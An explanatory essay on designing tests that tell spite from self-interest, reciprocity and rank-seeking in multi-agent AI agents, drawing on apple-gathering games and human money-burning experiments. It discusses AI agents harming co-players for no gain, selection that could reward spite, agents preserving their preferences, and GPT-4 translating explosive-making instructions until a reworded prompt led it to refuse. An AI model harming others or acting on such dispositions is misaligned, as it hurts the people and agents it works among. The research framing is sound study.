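# Testing whether AI agents harm others when harming brings them no gain

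## The question the test answers and how it works

Researchers often train or test AI agents in simulated worlds with several agents. In many of these worlds, one agent can disable another or take its resources, and some agents do. An agent may do this because it gains something or because it is disposed to harm others. To find out which, an experimenter can change the world so that harming others brings the agent no gain, or leaves it worse off, and see whether the harm continues. Economists have run experiments of this kind on people, but there is little direct evidence on AI systems.

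One such world is a grid on which two agents collect apples. Each apple is worth one point, and a new one grows in its place after a fixed wait. Agents can also fire a beam straight ahead, and an agent hit twice is removed from the game for a while. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the game under the name Gathering, to study how conflict emerges from competition over shared resources. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses a version with about 120 spots where apples grow. In this version, apples take 25 steps to regrow, and an agent hit twice is removed for 25 steps.

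Suppose one of the two agents fires at nearly every chance. It may be after the apples, since nobody competes for them while the other agent is away, or it may be after the other agent itself. The chase and the aim would be the same in either case, and the number of shots much the same, so a high rate of firing doesn't show which it is after. Leibo and colleagues, who used the rate of firing as their measure of aggressiveness, wrote that competition over the apples was the "only potential motivation" for tagging a rival, because a hit earns no points. That is correct about the scoring, but a trained agent could still have learned either to remove rivals or to maximise apples, since both habits can earn similar scores wherever apples are scarce.

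These agents learn through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action from what it observes. In Gathering, a neural network rates eight possible actions (steps, turns, firing, standing still), and the trained agent mostly takes the one with the highest rating. A reward is the number the agent receives from the environment after each step, here 1 for an apple and 0 for anything else. The return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. Leibo and colleagues discounted rewards by 1 per cent per step, so an apple 25 steps away counts for about 0.78 of an apple now. A co-player is any other agent in the same game, friendly or not.

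Harm here means an action that lowers a co-player's payoff. The gain from harming is the actor's return from harming minus the best return it could get without harming.

### Three versions of the apple game

Suppose, for illustration, that apples grow so slowly that two agents sharing the grid each pick one every five steps, while an agent alone picks two. Removing the co-player for 25 steps then yields five extra apples. If the chase takes ten steps in which the agent could have picked two apples, the net gain from harming is three apples, ignoring the discount. In this variant, harming raises the actor's return, so any agent that values apples has a reason to fire.

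In the neutral variant, harming neither raises nor lowers the actor's return. Awarding no points for a hit isn't enough to ensure this, since Gathering awards none and harming can still raise the actor's return there. The same can happen, less obviously, in the apple-harvesting game in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), where neither firing the beam nor taking a hit carries any reward. A patch of apples that the players strip bare stays bare for the rest of the episode, and a hit sends a player away for 50 steps. A hit can therefore raise the shooter's return by leaving fewer players to strip the patches.

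Making apples plentiful brings the game closer to neutral. Leibo and colleagues point out that when apples come back faster than one agent can pick them, an agent has no motive to remove a rival. But firing still uses a step that an agent among ripe apples could have spent picking one, so it leaves the agent slightly worse off.

A designer could make an agent's net gain from harming exactly zero by giving each agent its own orchard, so that removing the co-player frees no apples, and by letting the beam fire without using up a turn. The co-player would also have to lose its own beam, because otherwise removing it would protect the agent from being hit. The agent would then earn the same however often it fired, while its co-player would lose every apple it would have picked while removed. *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness* (Kimbrough and Reiss, 2012) reports a comparable experiment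 with people, who could harm anonymous others at no cost to themselves.

In the costly variant, the agent loses points for each shot it fires. If each shot in the walled orchards takes away one point, an agent that fires 40 times ends the episode 40 points lower, and the only result is the co-player's losses. The experimenter can raise the deduction until the agent stops firing, to measure how many points it will give up to harm the co-player. Here too, whether the agent gains from harming depends on its whole return, not on the points it loses for a single shot. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* describes another game, Cleanup, in which firing a beam takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target. Apples in Cleanup grow only if somebody clears waste from a river, and whoever clears it loses points. If the 50-point fines pushed a co-player into doing the clearing, the user of the beam could earn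 back far more than it lost by firing.

Whatever harm remains in the neutral or the costly variant is residual harm, and it is the quantity that the test measures.

### Spite and the motives that resemble it

The motive that most interests safety researchers here is spite, a preference for others to be worse off, for its own sake, even if one ends up worse off too. The Center on Long-Term Risk is a research organisation concerned with extreme suffering that advanced AI might cause. Its *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* informally defines an agent as spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences". "Intrinsically" means that the agent does not harm others as a means to apples, safety or anything else.

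In the Center's agenda for measuring such traits, Mia Taylor offers a more precise way to talk about motives in a neural network (Taylor, in *Measurement Research Agenda*). A system has a preference for some consequence if, across a wide range of contexts, including ones unlike its training, it chooses the actions it believes make that consequence more likely. An experimenter can therefore test the apple-picking agent by varying the context and observing where it shoots, without settling whether it feels malice.

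The Center's definition is broad because it includes the words "at least under some conditions". It covers generalized spite, which is directed at other agents in general; vengefulness, which is directed at agents that seem to have done wrong; and spite towards a particular group. An agent that is spiteful only towards one group could appear harmless if the experimenter never paired it with members of that group.

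Self-interest is the simplest rival explanation. A self-interested agent cares about its own return, so it harms others when doing so raises that return and has no reason to harm them when the gain is gone. An indifferent agent has no attitude to the co-player's payoff. Indifference often goes together with self-interest, but it adds a prediction for the neutral variant. If firing the beam does not lower its return, an indifferent agent has no reason to avoid firing, so it may fire at random, and some shots will hit the co-player.

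An agent motivated by reciprocity harms only those that have harmed it or that it expects to harm it. Reciprocity overlaps with vengefulness, which the Center counts as spite, and with self-interest, because firing back may teach an attacker to keep its distance. The Center does not count such punishment as spite when the agent punishes for the sake of the result. For the apple game, it is most useful to classify all harm that depends on the co-player's conduct as reciprocity, and to reserve "spite" for harm that does not.

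Inequality aversion is a dislike of unequal payoffs. It can lead an agent to shoot a co-player that has more apples, but gives no reason to shoot one that has as many or fewer. An agent may instead care about relative payoff, meaning that it wants to do well compared with others, as in a ranking. *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (Charness and Rabin, 2002) calls this motive competitive preferences, and combines it with inequality aversion and reciprocity in a single model of how people weigh one another's payoffs. Unlike an inequality-averse player, a competitive player wants the other's payoff to be low even when the other has less.

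The table sets out what each motive predicts, for agents that also value apples and can tell which version they are playing.

| Motive | Paying variant | Neutral variant | Costly variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Fires | No reason to fire | Holds fire |
| Indifference to the co-player | Fires, with nothing to hold it back | Stray shots, if any | Holds fire |
| Reciprocity | Fires, and more at a co-player that has attacked | Fires at a co-player that has attacked or seems about to | May pay to fire at an attacker; spares a peaceful co-player |
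| Inequality aversion | Fires, and more at a co-player that is ahead | Fires at a co-player that is ahead | May pay to fire if the shot narrows the gap |
| Concern for relative payoff | Fires | Fires if the shot improves its standing | May pay to fire if the co-player loses more than the shot costs |
| Spite | Fires | Fires at any co-player | Pays to fire, up to some price |

All six motives lead an agent to fire when harming the co-player benefits it, so the usual version of the game does little to distinguish them. The neutral variant removes the self-interested reason to fire, and adding even a small penalty for firing should stop an indifferent agent's stray shots. Agents motivated by reciprocity, inequality aversion or concern for relative payoff can still fire despite a penalty. To separate these motives from spite, the test must also vary the co-player, using one that has never attacked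 or one that has fewer apples than the agent.

Concern for relative payoff is the hardest motive to separate from spite. With two players, every apple the co-player loses improves the shooter's relative standing by one apple, so a competitive shot and a spiteful shot look the same. Using a ranking that the shot cannot change would help, and adding a third player might also help.

Experiments with people show how hard it is to separate these motives. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or refuses, leaving both with nothing. Some economists took refusals of low offers as a sign that people dislike inequality. Charness and Rabin objected that in these games players can reduce inequality by harming someone only when that person has also given them cause to retaliate, and that the only plausible way to harm also reduces inequality.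 They ran 29 games with 467 participants to separate the explanations. Participants lowered the players' total payoff for no material benefit more often when this increased inequality than when it reduced it, although Charness and Rabin warned that this comparison was also confounded. The same difficulty arises in research on punishment. As *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity* explains, a person who has been cheated is both poorer than the cheat and wronged by the cheat, and either could explain their anger. In the apple game, likewise, a co-player that has just fired will often have more apples.

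### Why the motive matters

A developer can stop harm that an agent does for gain by changing the incentives, for example by adding apples, shortening the absence after a hit, or imposing a fine for each shot that exceeds the gain. These measures work less well against spite, because a spiteful agent may accept a loss in order to inflict one. The Center on Long-Term Risk applies this to conflicts between powerful AI systems. When a fight destroys resources on both sides, a spiteful agent counts the other side's losses as partial compensation for its own, so the fight seems less bad to it than to a self-interested agent. Winning also seems more attractive, because the loser ends up with less. The Center also expects preferences to last longer than other features of an agent's policy, because agents will generally work to preserve them.

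The Center has so far offered only hypotheses about why training might produce spite. One is that spite could be a direct proxy for reward. If developers keep whichever agent scores highest, an agent can improve its chances of being kept by lowering the others' scores, even if its own score stays the same. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, likewise consider it plausible that selection on relative performance could favour spiteful, vengeful or aggressive dispositions in AI systems. Such selection also complicates the test, because an agent that has learned to pursue rank can gain from harming others even when doing so doesn't change how many apples it gets.

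A good test is harder to design because willingness to harm is not always a defect. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants AI systems to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour at times. It concedes that a less spiteful system might be easier to exploit, though it expects that effect to be small. It therefore asks for empirical work on tests that can tell spite from justified conflict.

Taylor takes up that request, listing spite and vengefulness among the properties that researchers should learn to measure because they could make AI systems more likely to start or escalate conflict. She proposes that researchers check whether different methods for measuring the same property agree and, where they disagree, which one better predicts behaviour in new settings. She also recommends making small changes, for instance to the wording, and searching for false positives and false negatives. There would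 be little evidence of general spite if an agent fired in the neutral apple game but left a co-player's savings alone in a trading game, or if a language model attacked when the instructions said "zap" but stopped when they said "injure".

The Center on Long-Term Risk has since moved its main effort from evaluating such properties to understanding how they emerge and how to steer them. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* still lists spitefulness as a trait of concern, but it now includes sadism too and covers situations outside conflict as well.

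## What harm without gain does and does not prove

If an agent keeps firing in the neutral or costly variant, the experimenter can count its shots. Inferring a motive from that count requires assumptions about how the agent chooses, and it helps to write the choice as a sum.

Let an agent's utility, the quantity it tries to make as large as possible, be its own payoff minus s times the other player's payoff. The number s measures spite. A selfish agent has s = 0, while an agent with s = 0.4 would give up as much as 0.4 of an apple to make its co-player lose one. Harming brings the agent a benefit g, costs it c and does damage d to the other player. The gain from harming is then g − c, and harming changes the agent's utility by

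(g − c) + s × d

The agent harms when this sum is above zero. In the paying variant, g − c is already positive, so selfish and spiteful agents both harm. In the neutral variant, g equals c, which leaves only s × d. Any positive s, however small, then makes the agent harm at every opportunity. A selfish agent gets zero either way, so the model doesn't predict whether it will harm.

The costly variant is more informative. An agent that harms at a net cost of k = c − g must have s × d > k, so s > k/d. If each shot in the walled orchards takes one point from the shooter and five from the co-player, an agent that shoots has s above 0.2. If it stops once the experimenter raises the shooter's loss to three points, its s is no higher than 0.6.

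The same arithmetic applies to the ultimatum game. A player who turns down $3 out of $10 gives up $3 to deprive the proposer of $7, which implies an s of at least 3/7, or 0.43. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, used refusals of this kind to estimate how spite varies among people. He used 130 demands from the last round of experiments in four countries, and a second game to estimate the kinder end of the range. He estimated that about 20 per cent of players had a weight equivalent to s = 0.9, another 52 per cent had a mild s of 0.22, and the remaining 28 per cent wished others well. Fixed weights did not fit the data, because they implied that some people were spiteful enough to demand $7 as proposers, when most proposers had asked for $6 or less. Levine therefore let each player's weight shift with how spiteful the opponent seemed, so his estimate includes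 reciprocity as well as spite.

Levine's theory implies that at least 20 per cent of people would deprive another player of money at a modest cost to themselves when the other player has no move to make. This situation is very close to the costly variant. Levine noted that nobody had yet run that experiment.

Applying s to machines raises two problems. First, Levine pointed out that the weight depends on the units of payoff. This is tolerable when everyone is paid in dollars, but the designer of a simulated world chooses the units. If an apple gives the agent 1 point and the co-player 10, an s of 0.4 per apple becomes 0.04 per point. Second, the agent must care about what it gives up. An agent that doesn't value its points will give up any number of them without spite, and it is far from clear that a language model values points awarded by a prompt. The experimenter can check by deducting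 the same number of points for a harmless action and seeing whether the agent then takes that action less often.

### Allowing for mistakes

No trained agent picks the better option every time. Economists often handle this with a logit model, in which mistakes happen but become rarer as they become more expensive:

P(harm) = 1 / (1 + exp(−B × [(g − c) + s × d]))

Here exp is the exponential function and B is the agent's sensitivity to utility. At B = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at very high B it almost always takes the better option. The table sets B at 1 and the damage at 5. Its last column is the spiteful agent's rate divided by the selfish agent's, which measures how strongly a single harmful act favors spite over selfishness as the explanation.

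| Net cost of harming | Selfish agent (s = 0) | Spiteful agent (s = 0.4) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 88% | 1.8 |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 5% | 27% | 5.7 |

When choices are noisy, one harmful act that requires the agent to give up points no longer proves that s exceeds k/d, because the selfish agent gives up three points to do harm in one case out of twenty. Harm is even weaker evidence in the neutral variant, where the agent gives up nothing to shoot. An experimenter who initially thought the selfish and spiteful agents equally likely should be only about 64 per cent confident that the agent is spiteful after seeing one such shot, compared with about 85 per cent if the agent gave up three points to shoot.

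More trials give a more precise estimate of the rate of harm, but they don't show what produces it. A rate of 88 per cent in the neutral variant determines only the product B × s × d, which is 2 here. An agent with s = 0.04 and B = 10 has the same product and the same rate. It is barely spiteful and very consistent, whereas the agent in the table is ten times as spiteful and rather erratic. At a net cost of 1, the erratic agent still harms 73 per cent of the time, while the consistent one harms about three times in 10,000.

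Testing at several net costs separates the two quantities. Whatever the value of B, the agent harms half the time when the net cost equals s × d, which is 2 for the spiteful agent in the table and 0 for the selfish one. B can then be estimated from how steeply the harm rate falls around that point. Testing at a single net cost can mislead, since a selfish agent at a net cost of 1 and a spiteful one at a net cost of 3 both harm 27 per cent of the time. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1993) used a similar approach to study giving in *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*. They randomly changed each participant's cost of giving after every decision to measure how people responded across the range.

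The 50 per cent baseline also assumes two options, but the agent in Gathering has eight. If all eight were equally good, it would fire 12.5 per cent of the time. With s = 0.4 and the same noise and damage, it fires about 51 per cent of the time in the neutral variant. For this agent, a firing rate near 50 per cent would therefore be strong evidence that something favours firing.

### A bias towards the action itself

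That something need not be spite. An agent may lean towards the harming action for reasons unrelated to the payoffs in front of it, such as a habit left over from training, or the action's place at the top of a menu. The simplest way to model this is to add a constant h to the sum:

(g − c) + s × d + h

When the damage is 5, a selfish agent with h = 2 does harm 88, 73 and 27 per cent of the time at net costs of 0, 1 and 3. The agent with s = 0.4 has exactly the same rates. Testing more net costs at this level of damage won't distinguish the two agents, because their formulas agree at every net cost.

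Changing the damage distinguishes the spiteful agent from the biased one. At a net cost of 1, the spiteful agent harms 27 per cent of the time if the act does no damage, 73 per cent if it does 5 and 95 per cent if it does 10. The biased agent stays at 73 per cent throughout. Sham harm sets the damage, d, to 0. The beam still fires, with the same appearance and cost, but the co-player loses nothing, so the damage cannot explain any firing that remains.

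The agent has to know that the sham beam does nothing. If a spiteful agent believes the beam works, it will keep firing and seem to have only a bias toward firing. Testing a weak beam and a strong one as well as the sham gives some protection against this error, because firing that increases with the damage is hard to explain by a constant bias.

Economists faced the same problem when studying generosity instead of harm. Some people may give because they enjoy giving, a motive economists call warm glow, and others because they care what the recipient gets. Anderson et al. observe that people who care only about the act will not give more when giving does more good. In most experiments, though, making a gift more valuable also made it cheaper for the giver, so either motive could explain a rise in giving.

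Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, varied the cost of giving and the benefit to others separately. They gave 32 students ten decisions about how many of 25 tokens to contribute to a group. A student earned 5 cents for each token kept. For each token contributed, the student got back 2 or 4 cents, so giving cost 3 cents or 1 cent, and every other member received between 2 and 12 cents. Students gave more when giving cost less and when others received more. In groups of four where each other member received 6 cents, cutting the cost from 3 cents to 1 raised the average contribution from 10.5 tokens to 14.3. In pairs where giving cost 1 cent, raising the other person's return from 2 cents to 12 increased the average from 6.7 tokens to 14.5. Goeree and colleagues concluded that warm glow could not be the whole explanation, and they fitted a logit model that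 included both noise and concern for others.

Those findings are about kindness in people, but the same design works for harm, with a fee for the harmful act set against the size of the victim's loss.

Analysis can still go wrong after a good experiment. Palfrey and Prisbrey later concluded that warm glow drove giving in their experiments, but Levine disputed this using their data. When a contribution cost the giver a net 1 or 2 units, people gave in 27 per cent of decisions if each member received 3 units and in 79 per cent if each received 15, a large response to the good done. Levine blamed their statistical model, which let warm glow differ between people but assumed that everyone cared equally about others, and so averaged the few who cared with the many who didn't. An experimenter who pools agents from many training runs and fits a single value of s could make the same mistake.

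### Formal tests of intention

Computer scientists have proposed a similar test for whether an AI system intends an outcome. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action guaranteed the outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He would have left the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay anyway, so he intended to collect the money. He would still have lit the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it.

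In the apple game, the experimenter could have a trapdoor remove the co-player for 25 steps whether or not the agent fires. The co-player's loss is then the same under both choices, so s × d drops out of the comparison. A spiteful agent no longer has a reason to fire, while an agent with a fixed bias keeps firing as before. In this simple model, the dud beam separates the two agents in the same way, except that it prevents the loss under both choices instead of guaranteeing it. The two tests could give different results for an agent that wants to be the one who causes the loss, since it might keep shooting at a co-player who is about to fall anyway.

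Intended harm includes more than spite. Ward and colleagues also count the means to an end as intended, so a robot sent for coffee intends to get the beans. Similarly, a selfish agent that shoots a rival for its apples intends to remove the rival, because it would not shoot if the rival were leaving anyway. This test can distinguish harm that an agent aims at from harm that is a by-product, but telling spite from self-interest also requires a variant in which harming gains the agent nothing or leaves it worse off.

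Their behavioural version of the test requires no knowledge of the agent's goals. The experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes course. They apply it to CoinRun, a video game in which a coin normally sits at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained on these levels kept running to the end even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so by this test it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

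For this version to match the agent's actual intentions, Ward and colleagues need two assumptions. The agent must respond optimally to every change in its world, and it must depart from its usual behaviour only when doing so is strictly better. The second assumption may not hold in the neutral variant. A selfish agent there is indifferent between firing and waiting, so it might, for no reason, fire when the co-player is safe and wait when the trapdoor is about to open. The test would then conclude that it intended harm. A small fee for firing prevents this by giving a selfish agent a reason to wait in both cases.

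Language models pose a different difficulty, because the experimenter often changes the outcome by changing the text. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when a user asked, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have alerted the model to what it was translating, or shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. Telling a model that its attack "does no damage" could have similar side effects, so a change in its behaviour isn't necessarily a response to the damage.

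No set of prices and damages can also establish the agent's preferences from its choices alone. Reversing both the sign of B in the logit formula and the agent's preferences leaves every probability the same. The reversed version describes an agent that dislikes points, wishes its co-player well and reliably picks the option it likes less. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove more generally that any behaviour is compatible with any set of preferences, given a suitable account of how the agent turns preferences into actions. Watching the agent in more environments does not show which preferences it has, and neither does choosing the simplest explanation, because the reversed one is about as simple as the original.

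An experimenter can resolve this by assuming something that behaviour alone cannot establish, in this case that B is positive. That seems safe for an agent that gathers apples competently, but assuming perfect rationality is much riskier. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that wrongly treating a person as rational can leave an observer with a worse estimate of what the person wants than before watching, and it argues for modelling people's errors explicitly. An experimenter who leaves h and B out of the sum runs that risk.

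### Ranking as a hidden payoff

All of this assumes that the experimenter knows what the agent gains, which is harder to establish when agents are ranked against each other. If an agent loses 1 point by harming a victim who loses 5, it has fewer points than before but has gained 4 on the victim. When reward depends on rank, a variant in which harming loses the agent points can still reward it for harming.

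In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld describes how this happens in tournaments where people submit programs to play against one another. Suppose players can occasionally inflict a loss of 100 on an opponent, undetected and at no loss to themselves. A player rewarded for its own score has no reason to do this, but a player rewarded for its rank always has a reason to, and would even sacrifice a little of its own score for the chance.

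The size of the incentive depends on how many players are in the contest. When two players are ranked against each other, the game is zero-sum, so whatever one loses the other gains. In a large field, a randomly chosen victim is unlikely to be a close rival. If the actor's result is compared with the average of the other players' results, an act that loses the actor 1 and the victim 5 helps the actor when it has up to four opponents, makes no difference with five, and hurts it with more. Oesterheld adds that a big tournament can still become zero-sum between two front-runners who recognise each other.

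He proposes splitting the entrants into two groups, having each program play only against programs from the other group, and ranking it only within its own. Nobody then competes for a place with anyone they can harm. However, each program meets about half as many opponents, so its score is less informative. The incentive to harm opponents can also return if the organisers publish the programs. An outsider can then run an ordinary tournament with them and publish a different table, and entrants who care about prestige may prepare for that one.

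Selection can create a ranking even when nobody has announced one. In a hypothetical population, each player normally earns 1 from a meeting and can give up c to reduce its partner's earnings by d, where c + d = 1. Harming therefore lowers the player's own earnings from that meeting. Players choose whom to visit and learn to favour peaceful hosts. Occasionally, a player compares its average earnings per meeting with a partner's and copies the partner if the partner earns more.

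If one harmful player joins, nobody visits it, so its only meeting is with the peaceful host it visits, and its average is d. The host gets c from that visit and, on average, has two other meetings with peaceful players at 1 each, so its own average is (2 + c)/3. The host starts copying its attacker when d is larger than that, which happens when the damage is more than three times what the attacker gives up, as when it gives up 1 to destroy 5. In simulations with 50 players and a million rounds, harm also took over completely when the damage was large enough relative to the attacker's loss. It died out when players copied the highest total earnings instead of the highest average.

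Each simulated player followed a fixed rule, either to harm or to refrain, and had no motives. Anyone who tested one of the survivors in a single meeting would have seen it accept a loss to harm others for no visible gain, even though the copying process had rewarded that behavior. AI agents that developers have selected by comparing scores could likewise harm others for no visible gain because the selection rewarded it.

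An agent might also care about its standing relative to the other player, even when standing earns it nothing. Its utility would then be its own payoff plus r times its lead. With two players, this equals (1 + r) times its own payoff minus r times the other's, which is equivalent to the spite model with s = r/(1 + r). For example, if r is two-thirds, s is 0.4. No combination of prices and damages can therefore separate spite from concern for standing when there are only two players.

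Adding players can help distinguish competitiveness from spite. An agent that wants to be ahead of the average will give up less of its own payoff to harm one individual as the group grows, because the harm hardly moves the average. With five opponents instead of one, its effective s drops from 0.4 to 0.08, while a spiteful agent will still give up as much to harm its victim. Levine suspected that the spite in his own estimates might be "competitiveness". A four-player experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues had found very little spite, as would be expected if players were competitive. Yet when Levine divided his estimates by the number of opponents, they still predicted more harm than the experiment had found. The players in that experiment had met only once and could not retaliate, so he took this as a sign that retaliation accounted for some of the spite in his estimates that competitiveness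 did not explain.

Whether concern for rank should count as spite is partly a matter of definition. Fehr and Schmidt (2006), surveying economists' theories of concern for others, list "relative income and envy" separately from "altruism and spitefulness". One reason to separate them is that a competitive agent would be just as happy to pull ahead by earning more, and loses interest in harming anyone it isn't comparing itself with. One reason to merge them is that wanting a lead over someone includes wanting them to have less. Another is that the victim of a two-player contest loses the same five apples whether the agent acts from rivalry or spite.

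The distinction matters in tests of AI agents because the remedies differ. If the reward depends on rank, harming others brings the agent an ordinary gain, so the variant was not neutral, and splitting the groups should stop the harm. If the agent gives up reward to get ahead when no reward depends on rank, changing the groups affects only whom it tries to beat. An experimenter who has run only a two-player test should report that the result could reflect either spite or concern for rank.

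## Experiments in which people can destroy money for no gain

A money-burning game lets people destroy someone else's money without gaining any themselves. In 1998, Levine remarked that nobody had run such a test on players who could not respond. Zizzo and Oswald ran one that came close that same year. *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?* (Zizzo and Oswald, 2001) describes their sessions at Warwick University with 116 people, mostly students, in groups of four.

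The players first earned money by betting. In each of ten rounds, the computer gave two of the four players 100 doblons each and the other two 130. A doblon was an invented currency unit worth 0.6 pence. Each player chose how many to stake on a one-in-three chance of tripling them. The two players who received 130 a round were also later given 500 as a gift. They were chosen by the alphabetical order of surnames, and everyone knew this. After the betting, the favoured players had about £11 each on average and the others about £6.

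Each player then saw everyone's total and could pay to "eliminate" any part of anyone's money. Destroying one doblon cost 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 or 0.25 doblons, depending on the session. Players decided once, behind screens that hid them from one another, and left the building one at a time. This was a costly variant because players paid to destroy money and could not keep any of what they destroyed.

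Even so, 62.5 per cent of the players burned, and the average player lost 48.7 per cent of their earnings. Zizzo and Oswald had expected a price of 0.25 to stop most of the burning, but the share of players who burned was unrelated to the price. The average amount burned fell from 940 doblons at the three lower prices to 525 at the highest, though not every statistical test confirmed the drop.

By the formula in the previous section, a player who pays 0.25 to destroy 1 has a spite weight s above 0.25. If people's weights were spread evenly, fewer would burn money as the price rose. The share of players who burned money stayed level as the price rose from 0.02 to 0.25, which suggests either that most burners had weights well above 0.25, or that something besides the price and the damage decided whether they burned, such as a tendency to use any option they were given. Zizzo and Oswald had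 the impression that the players thought the price was low.

Because some players might have misunderstood the game, the experimenters explained aloud in 16 of the 29 sessions that nobody could make money by destroying other people's money. Among players who seemed to understand the game, 58 per cent of those who heard this still burned other people's money, compared with 67 per cent of those who did not hear it. The average loss was higher with the explanation than without it.

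The rules also had a loophole, and a similar one could spoil an AI test. No balance could end below zero, so a player who expected the others to burn everything could burn for free. About a quarter of the burners went below zero before the computer corrected their balances, but so did about a quarter of the non-burners, which suggests that few people exploited the rule.

The design can't isolate spite. The poorer players targeted the gifts much more than the winnings, which suggests that they resented how the money had been handed out. The favoured players targeted the winnings more than the gifts, and Zizzo and Oswald suggest that they expected to lose their money and retaliated in advance. One of them wrote on the questionnaire, "So I fried them first". In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo weakened this motive by carrying out only one randomly chosen player's decisions. A player whose decisions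 counted could not lose money to anyone else's, so expecting to be burned was no longer a reason to burn. Almost half of the players still burned money, destroying about 23 per cent of the others' earnings.

### The joy-of-destruction game

For *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) wanted a game without the inequality. They recruited 40 undergraduates at Tilburg University and anonymously paired each student with one partner for the whole experiment.

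In each round, each student rated a random number of magazine advertisements, from one to three, and earned a fixed sum for each. Partners therefore had the same expected income, though their actual incomes could differ. Each student then chose how much of the partner's income to destroy, from nothing to 80 cents in 10-cent steps. Destroying was free and earned the student nothing, which makes this a neutral variant. Rating took far longer than destroying, so the students had less reason to think that the experimenters expected them to destroy something.

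In the open treatment, students learned what their partner had done. In the hidden treatment, each student also lost a random amount between nothing and €1.60, with every 10-cent step equally likely, and saw only the total loss. To make up for this, students earned €1.20 per advertisement instead of 80 cents. The random losses only partly hid the partner's choice, because a total above €1.60 proved that the partner had destroyed some of the money. A student who destroyed the full 80 cents had about a 47 per cent chance of being exposed in this way in any round, compared with about 6 per cent for one who destroyed 10 cents.

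Students destroyed money in 8.5 per cent of decisions in the open treatment and 39.4 per cent in the hidden one. Destruction faded after the first few rounds in the open treatment but not in the hidden one. In both, it rose sharply in the last round, when a partner could no longer retaliate. If students had wanted to close an expected gap in earnings, those who had earned little would have destroyed more than others, but they did not. Students in the hidden treatment also did not destroy more after suffering larger losses.

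Abbink and Sadrieh interpret the rate of destruction when choices were hidden as a sign that people get emotional pleasure from being nasty. They attribute the low rate when choices were open to fear of retaliation, not kindness. They acknowledge that students might also have destroyed their partners' money to do better than them, or because they expected their partners to destroy theirs.

Because destroying money was free, some students may also have done it out of indifference, since eight of the nine amounts they could choose destroyed something. Students who did destroy money in the hidden treatment destroyed about 41 cents on average, close to the 45 cents expected from picking at random among the eight positive amounts. This is consistent with some students choosing carelessly when they had nothing to fear, but equally consistent with moderate spite. A small charge for destroying money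 would have helped to distinguish the two.

In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009), two players received the same amount of money and decided once, simultaneously, whether to pay to reduce the other's. In one treatment, the other player's money might also be destroyed at random. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), which reviews the experiments that followed from Abbink and Sadrieh's, reports that players paid one unit for every five they destroyed. It reports that 10 per cent of players destroyed money in the treatment without random destruction, and 25.8 per cent did so in the treatment with it.

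Since the players never met again, fear of retaliation can't explain the difference. Neither can a wish to see the other player lose money, because people who cared only about the damage should have burned less under cover. Suppose nature would have destroyed the money half the time. Burning then makes a difference only in the other half, so the expected damage per unit spent drops from 5 to 2.5, and a player would need an s above 0.4 to burn, rather than above 0.2. Abbink and Herrmann explain the difference by a moral cost of being nasty, which cover reduces. In the formula, this cost would be a negative h, a reluctance about the act itself that keeps some people from burning when the other player would know they had done it.

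Even in a single round, players may burn because they fear being burned. Jeon and Mago report that 56.3 per cent of the burners in the hidden treatment, and 85.7 per cent in the open one, expected the other player to burn. About 11 per cent of all players in the hidden treatment, and between 1 and 2 per cent in the open one, burned without expecting this. However, the expectation may result from the inclination to burn rather than cause it, because people inclined to burn may assume that others are like them.

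### Destroying money or declining to create it

In both of those games, the victim could burn money too. In *Reference Point Effects in Antisocial Preferences*, Abbink, Masclet and van Veelen (2011) let only one player burn money and tested whether the description of the choice matters. Of the 318 participants in Rennes, half made decisions and the other half could only say what they expected.

In one task, both players started with 50 points, and the decider could pay 10 to destroy the other player's 50, leaving the decider with 40 and the other player with none. Other deciders started with 40 points while the other player had none, and they could add 10 to their own total and 50 to the other player's. Both versions had the same two possible outcomes, but in the second the harmful option was to refuse to add the points. Across 14 such pairs of tasks, one player started the destruction version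 with 50 points or close to it, while the other started with as many as 600.

Deciders chose the harmful outcome about equally often, in 25.2 per cent of decisions about destroying and 24.0 per cent of decisions about creating. If many people had preferred to act, or to leave things as they were, one rate should have been higher than the other. Abbink and colleagues argue against the possibility that people acted to please the experimenter for the same reason.

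But whom they harmed depended on whether the choice was about destroying or creating. When it was about destroying, deciders burned most often when both players had the same amount, and more often when ahead than when behind. Of the deciders who were ahead in some choices and behind in others, 26 burned more when ahead and 12 burned more when behind. When the choice was about creating, harm no longer peaked when the players were equal, and deciders harmed more often when behind than when ahead.

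People acted as if they liked to extend a lead under the first wording and as if they disliked falling behind under the second. An experiment with only one wording would have shown only one of these patterns. No fixed preference over the two payoffs, including any fixed value of s, can produce both. Abbink and colleagues suggest that the option to destroy puts people in a competitive frame of mind and the option to create puts them in a cooperative one. The players affected by these choices expected envy under both wordings, as had the experimenters.

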